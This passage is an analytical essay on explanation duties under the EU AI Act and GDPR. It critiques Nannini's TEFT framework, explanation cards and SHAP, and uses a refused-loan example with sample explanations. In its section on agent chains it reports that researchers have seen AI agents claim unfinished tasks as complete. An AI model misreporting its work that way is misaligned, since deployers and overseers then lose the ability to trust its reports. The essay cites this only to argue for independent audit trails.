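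*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives a reason to doubt SHAP's top ranking, arguing that SHAP and counterfactuals can be uninformative about complex models unless the recipient also learns where the explanation holds. In one example, a bank tells a 32-year-old loan applicant to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. With a complex model, a balance above $14,000 may not work, and the advice may no longer hold when she has saved the money at 34, although she will naturally assume otherwise.

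The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if it holds throughout some region around the suggested change or around the applicant's present situation, and uninformative if it holds in neither. An explanation card states the limits of these regions in plain language. One sample card, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, tells an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 DM. It adds that the advice still holds if the applicant saves more and does not open a checking account, but a new job or more dependants could change the decision.

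In the SHAP example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease. The SHAP values for age are higher for older patients, so the doctor may conclude that the model would give an older patient a higher risk. But for one patient, the predicted risk falls as the age input rises. The card therefore shows how much predictions change with age among the 50 most similar patients. A wide range is a sign that the doctor should not draw that conclusion. The problem does not arise if the model is additive, which strengthens the case for additive models in hiring.

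Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP four points out of five for stability, whereas the Explanation Cards proposal shows that SHAP values are only as stable as the model. An employer with a complex hiring model should therefore test SHAP on that model before relying on the ranking. The cards have their own weaknesses. Their designers have not yet tested them on users, each method and use needs a different card, and the company that wants to defend its decision would write the card. A card also reveals more about where a model's decisions change, so companies may object that it exposes trade secrets.

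### How far the draft standard can help

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, which Nannini is helping to write, covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. In early 2026 it was a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, according to Nannini and colleagues. CEN and CENELEC aimed to complete the AI Act standards in the last quarter of 2026, and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. In October 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* still described the standards as under development.

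The finished standard could specify what providers must tell deployers and how to check it, since the Commission asked the standards bodies for "objectively verifiable criteria". That would fill much of the gap in Article 13. It would not fill the gap in Article 86, because the presumption of compliance covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, and the right to explanation is in Chapter IX. An employer might receive better information from its provider and still not know whether its letter to the applicant is good enough. The standard also cannot settle disputes over trade secrets or create duties for lower-risk systems.

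An international standard, ISO/IEC 12792:2025, already classifies the information that a transparent AI system should disclose. Providers can use it, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

### When several systems act in a chain

In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026), Nannini and colleagues extend the problem to AI agents that use other companies' tools. A hiring agent might read a CV, check a qualification with an outside service, pass the results to another agent for ranking and email a rejection. The employer would owe the applicant an explanation of a decision that several organisations' systems had shaped.

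The paper argues that transparency duties reach beyond an agent's user to everyone whose rights or interests its actions affect. Its examples are someone who receives an agent's email and someone whose account an agent changes through another company's software. The first example fits Article 50 well, but the second requires a broad reading of it, since the account holder may never interact with the agent directly.

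The argument about records is stronger. To explain a result, the provider needs to know why the agent chose one tool over another, why it changed its plan, and which earlier finding affected a later step. Nannini and colleagues say none of the common agent frameworks they examined, including LangChain and AutoGen, produces an audit trail that meets Article 12. An agent's own account is not enough, because researchers have seen agents report unfinished tasks as complete. The provider therefore has to check independently what happened, while keeping no more personal data than the GDPR allows.

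Testing every path in advance is not realistic either, because an agent that can choose among k tools at each of n steps has up to kⁿ possible paths. With ten tools and five steps, that is up to 100,000.

Outside tools also create a legal problem. Article 25(4) requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about the information the providers need. But an agent that finds a new tool while running may get it from a company that has no contract with the provider. Nannini and colleagues conclude that such companies fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, and that recital 88 only encourages them to cooperate. If the outside service wrongly reported that the applicant's degree did not exist, the employer would have to explain a rejection based on that error, but the Act might not require the service to say how the error happened.

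## The TEFT framework: what each party gains and risks from disclosure

The Act does not define what counts as a sufficient explanation, so a bank that refuses a loan largely decides for itself how much to tell the customer. Nannini designed the Transparency-Explainability Functionality and Tensions (TEFT) framework to show which interests affect that decision. It has four components: actors and their goals, the benefits behind those goals, the costs of pursuing them, and possible negative impacts.

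Providers and deployers form one group, which includes both the bank and the company that supplies its scoring model. The second group, oversight bodies, includes regulators, sector authorities and standards organisations. The third group is affected persons and the associations that represent them. The table condenses Nannini's diagram.

| | Providers and deployers | Oversight bodies | Affected persons |
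|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Commercial advantage through opacity | Law enforcement | Protection of their rights through more disclosure |
| Benefits | Freer development, protected secrets, less work on explanations, lower liability | Legal compliance that still leaves room for AI business | Intact rights and enough knowledge to contest a decision |
| Costs | A reputation for ignoring the law and people's rights | Money and expert staff | Effort to understand explanations and contest decisions; harm from the system itself |
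| Possible harm if the goal is met | Fines and bad publicity if violations occur | Oversight so heavy that it discourages development | Information overload |
| Possible harm if it is not met | Leaked secrets, users gaming the system, costlier explanations, liability for inaccurate ones | Inability to judge explanations; poor coordination between member states | No useful explanation and no way to exercise their rights |

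Nannini assumes that companies want opacity, so their column lists the benefits of disclosing little, and the bottom row lists the risks of disclosure. This layout explains well why a bank might send a vague letter, but it leaves out what the bank can gain from a clear one. A customer who sees that the bank used an outdated debt figure can correct it, and the bank may then make a loan it would have wrongly refused. Nannini mentions that companies can benefit from demonstrating a model's integrity, but the diagram has no place for this benefit.

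He adds that applicants who face language barriers or have little money will find it harder to understand and contest a decision, and that small companies will find it harder than large ones to afford compliance.

### Three explanations of one refused loan

Nannini distinguishes three contexts in which a company explains its system, and expects more transparency where the stakes are high, as in finance or healthcare. Suppose an applicant wants to borrow €20,000 from a bank, earns €31,000 a year and owes €14,000 according to a credit register. A model scores the application 52 out of 100, and the bank normally lends at 60 or more. A loan officer reviews the case and refuses the loan.

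In internal monitoring, data scientists at the bank or the software company use explanations to debug and improve the model. These can be very detailed, but accuracy may not be the first priority because they serve no legal purpose. The bank's note might read:

> The score is 52, compared with an average of 64 and a cut-off of 60. The SHAP values are −11 for existing debt, −4 for income, −2 for time in current job and +5 for payment history. They were estimated from a small sample, and the value for time in job changed sign on a second run. It would be worth checking whether the debt figure is current.

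The diagram lists no liability, trade-secret or reputational risks in this context, while the text describes them as minimal. They are minimal only while the note stays inside the company. The note could become evidence in a discrimination case, and if a colleague copies its unreliable estimates into a letter to the customer, the bank will have given a wrong explanation.

In the oversight context, the bank explains itself to a regulator, usually the financial supervisor. The explanation has to be both detailed and accurate because the regulator may use it to identify violations. It need not rely on XAI methods. The bank might write:

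> We use version 3.2 of our supplier's model to score consumer loan applications. Applications below 60 points go to a loan officer, who can still approve them and did so in 9% of cases last year. This application scored 52. The model used an income of €31,000 and debts of €14,000, which we took from the credit register on 3 November. We attach the officer's notes, the system logs and the model's error rates by age and sex.

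Disclosing the error rates exposes the bank to liability, since they might reveal discrimination. The diagram again lists no trade-secret or reputational risk. The text is more realistic, saying only that confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk to secrets. The bank's reputation is also at risk if the regulator finds a violation and announces a fine.

The third context is the bank's dealings with the applicant. Here the explanation must be accurate and understandable to someone without technical training:

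> We refused your application for a €20,000 loan. A computer model gave it 52 points out of 100, and we normally lend at 60 or more. A loan officer reviewed your application and also decided against it. The main reason was that you already owe €14,000 and earn €31,000 a year. We took the debt figure from the credit register on 3 November. If the figure is wrong, please send us proof and we will look at your application again.

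All three risks apply to this letter. The bank may be liable if the stated reason is not the real one, the applicant may publish the letter, and people who compare many such letters could work out parts of the model. The letter goes beyond a minimal reading of Article 86, which does not mention input data. It comes closer to the explanation BEUC wants, which would cover the system's purpose, the specific data used and how they led to the outcome.

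The bank's letter can be accurate and still mislead an applicant, who might conclude that repaying €5,000 would be enough. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies this kind of mistake by showing participants a chart of what affected the score of Alex, a fictional applicant refused credit with a score of 31. They have to judge whether the chart shows, for example, what Alex could change to reach 50, or whether on-time payment matters most for all applicants. A chatbot then helps them work out what they can and cannot conclude from the chart. TEFT lists information overload as a danger for affected persons, but not false conclusions from a short and correct explanation.

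### Partial disclosure and its timing

Nannini proposes that companies disclose selected parts of a system rather than all of it. One option is to explain individual relationships in the model, such as how debt affects a credit score. A bank could publish a curve that shows the score falling steeply once debts exceed 40% of yearly income. An applicant whose debts come to 45% would see why debt counted against them and could argue that the rule is unfair to people in their position. The curve would not show whether the bank had the right debt figure or why the loan officer agreed with the score. If the model's inputs interact, the curve may not apply to the applicant's case.

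Nannini also suggests publishing performance figures, including accuracy, the number of contested decisions and the revisions that followed. If the bank had reversed 40 of 300 contested refusals, the applicant would know that a challenge sometimes works, but not why the bank refused their application. Accuracy figures are least reliable for refused applicants like this one, because a bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have done so.

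The remaining option is a set of anonymised case summaries. One might describe a customer with a similar income whom the bank refused, then accepted a year later after they had repaid half their debt. This would give the applicant a realistic idea of what might help, but the same step might not work for them, because the two may differ in ways the summary omits. The bank would choose the cases, and too much detail could identify someone.

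Nannini connects these proposals to Articles 14, 15 and 10 of the Act, but none of those articles requires a bank to publish such material. The proposals therefore depend on the bank choosing to publish it, and his own account of the bank's incentives gives reason to doubt that it would.

He would also vary disclosure over a system's life. Companies could keep early research secret to protect their ideas, although he warns that biased techniques may spread if outsiders have no say. During design and development, companies would disclose selected information and collect feedback from users. After deployment, they would maintain secure arrangements for explaining the system, and users could take part in these.

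In the loan case, the applicant would learn nothing while the software company was choosing the model's inputs. During development, the bank could test draft letters on customers. The applicant would receive their own explanation only after deployment, and its quality would depend on records the company had made years earlier. The company can therefore keep its research secret from the public and still allow for a good explanation later, but only if it documents its choices. Sapienza and Palmirani (2026), in *Explainability, Standardisation, and the AI Act*, make a related proposal for layered explanations that adapt to different people's needs across the system's life. They warn that static standards could become obsolete, especially for AI agents that make decisions in sequence.

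### What the framework leaves undecided

Suppose the applicant asks how many points they lose for each €1,000 of debt, and the software company objects that the answer would reveal its model. TEFT identifies both interests but provides no weights, thresholds or other rule for deciding between them. Nannini plans to develop metrics and thresholds for the costs, risks and benefits of transparency.

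In TEFT's defence, a single formula would be hard to justify because courts have settled similar conflicts in different ways. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* discusses COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict reoffending. Courts there accepted that the program was proprietary and could remain unexplained, since the decision had a separate rationale. In Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice instead required interests to be weighed in each case.

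Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, worries that even this weighing could hinder accountability and argues that trade secrets should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases. TEFT could adopt that as a default rule without changing its other parts. The software company would then have to show why the applicant's case was exceptional.

*LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on large language models, also treats the conflict between transparency and competition as something to "navigate rather than resolve", but it pairs its tensions with practical measures. Where automation conflicts with human oversight, for instance, it has organisations distinguish between types of review and require explicit justification. TEFT's proposals for partial disclosure are a start on such measures, but Nannini does not say which conflict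 calls for which proposal.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 may provide some thresholds, though not one for trade secrets. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that the draft reached the enquiry stage in spring 2026 but was not final in June.

A bank would also get conflicting advice on how detailed to make its letter. In his diagram, Nannini says that explanations to the public might not be granular, to avoid overwhelming non-experts. In his text, he says they may need more granularity than explanations for internal monitoring or oversight. The two statements are compatible if "granular" means technical detail in the diagram and relevance to one person's case in the text, though Nannini doesn't draw this distinction himself. The sample letter, for example, has fewer numbers than the data scientists' note but more information about what the applicant can do next.

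Two studies suggest that it is useful. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of a bank's credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, so shortening them would have solved only the first problem.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested the effect of adding a reason to an explanation. In one scenario, a bank tells Cora, a rejected applicant, that it would still have refused her if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. A second version adds that the reason is her age, 57. The study reports that people prefer explanations with the added reason. Cora would also need that reason for an age discrimination complaint, which illustrates the conflict between usefulness and liability that TEFT describes.

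Combining providers and deployers is a more serious flaw. The bank owes the applicant an explanation, but the software company knows how the model works and may want to keep that from the bank. A third company may be involved if the software runs on a general-purpose model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes this problem for hiring software. The model's maker owes the software company only the information in Annex XII, a subset of what the AI Office and national authorities can see. Trade secrets can reduce it further, yet the software company must still show that its product complies with the Act. An employer or bank that buys the product is one step further from the model's maker.

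Nannini could reply that the bank and its supplier both benefit from telling the public little, and that one organisation may fill both roles. Grouping them together is reasonable for a simple overview of who wants disclosure, but it hides the dispute between them, which can determine what the applicant learns.

As an alternative, *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) starts from the deployer's obligations to the people around it and derives the provider's obligations from them. If the bank must tell the applicant why the score was low, the software company must give the bank the means to find out. The paper criticises several existing tools, including ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, for looking only at the system or its developer. TEFT avoids that mistake by including regulators and affected persons, and it could adopt the paper's approach by giving providers and deployers separate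 columns.

TEFT also has no clear place for the loan officer, who is not a data scientist, an auditor or the person affected. *Transparency as Answerability* includes a case study of recruiters who accept or reject automated answers. It argues that people cannot exercise real oversight if they have the right information but no authority or practical chance to act on it. If the bank expects its officers to follow the score, the applicant gains little from reading that an officer reviewed the case.

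### Use by later researchers

Later researchers have cited Nannini's paper without adopting its framework. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* cites the paper twice, both times on how the explanation duties in the GDPR and the AI Act relate to each other. It does not use TEFT's actors, components or contexts.

In the two years since the paper appeared, nobody seems to have published work that applies TEFT to a real AI system or tests whether it improves decisions about disclosure. Such a test would not be hard to set up. Two groups of bank staff could write letters about the same refused loans, one group with the framework and one without. Applicants could then say which letters helped them correct an error or decide whether to complain.
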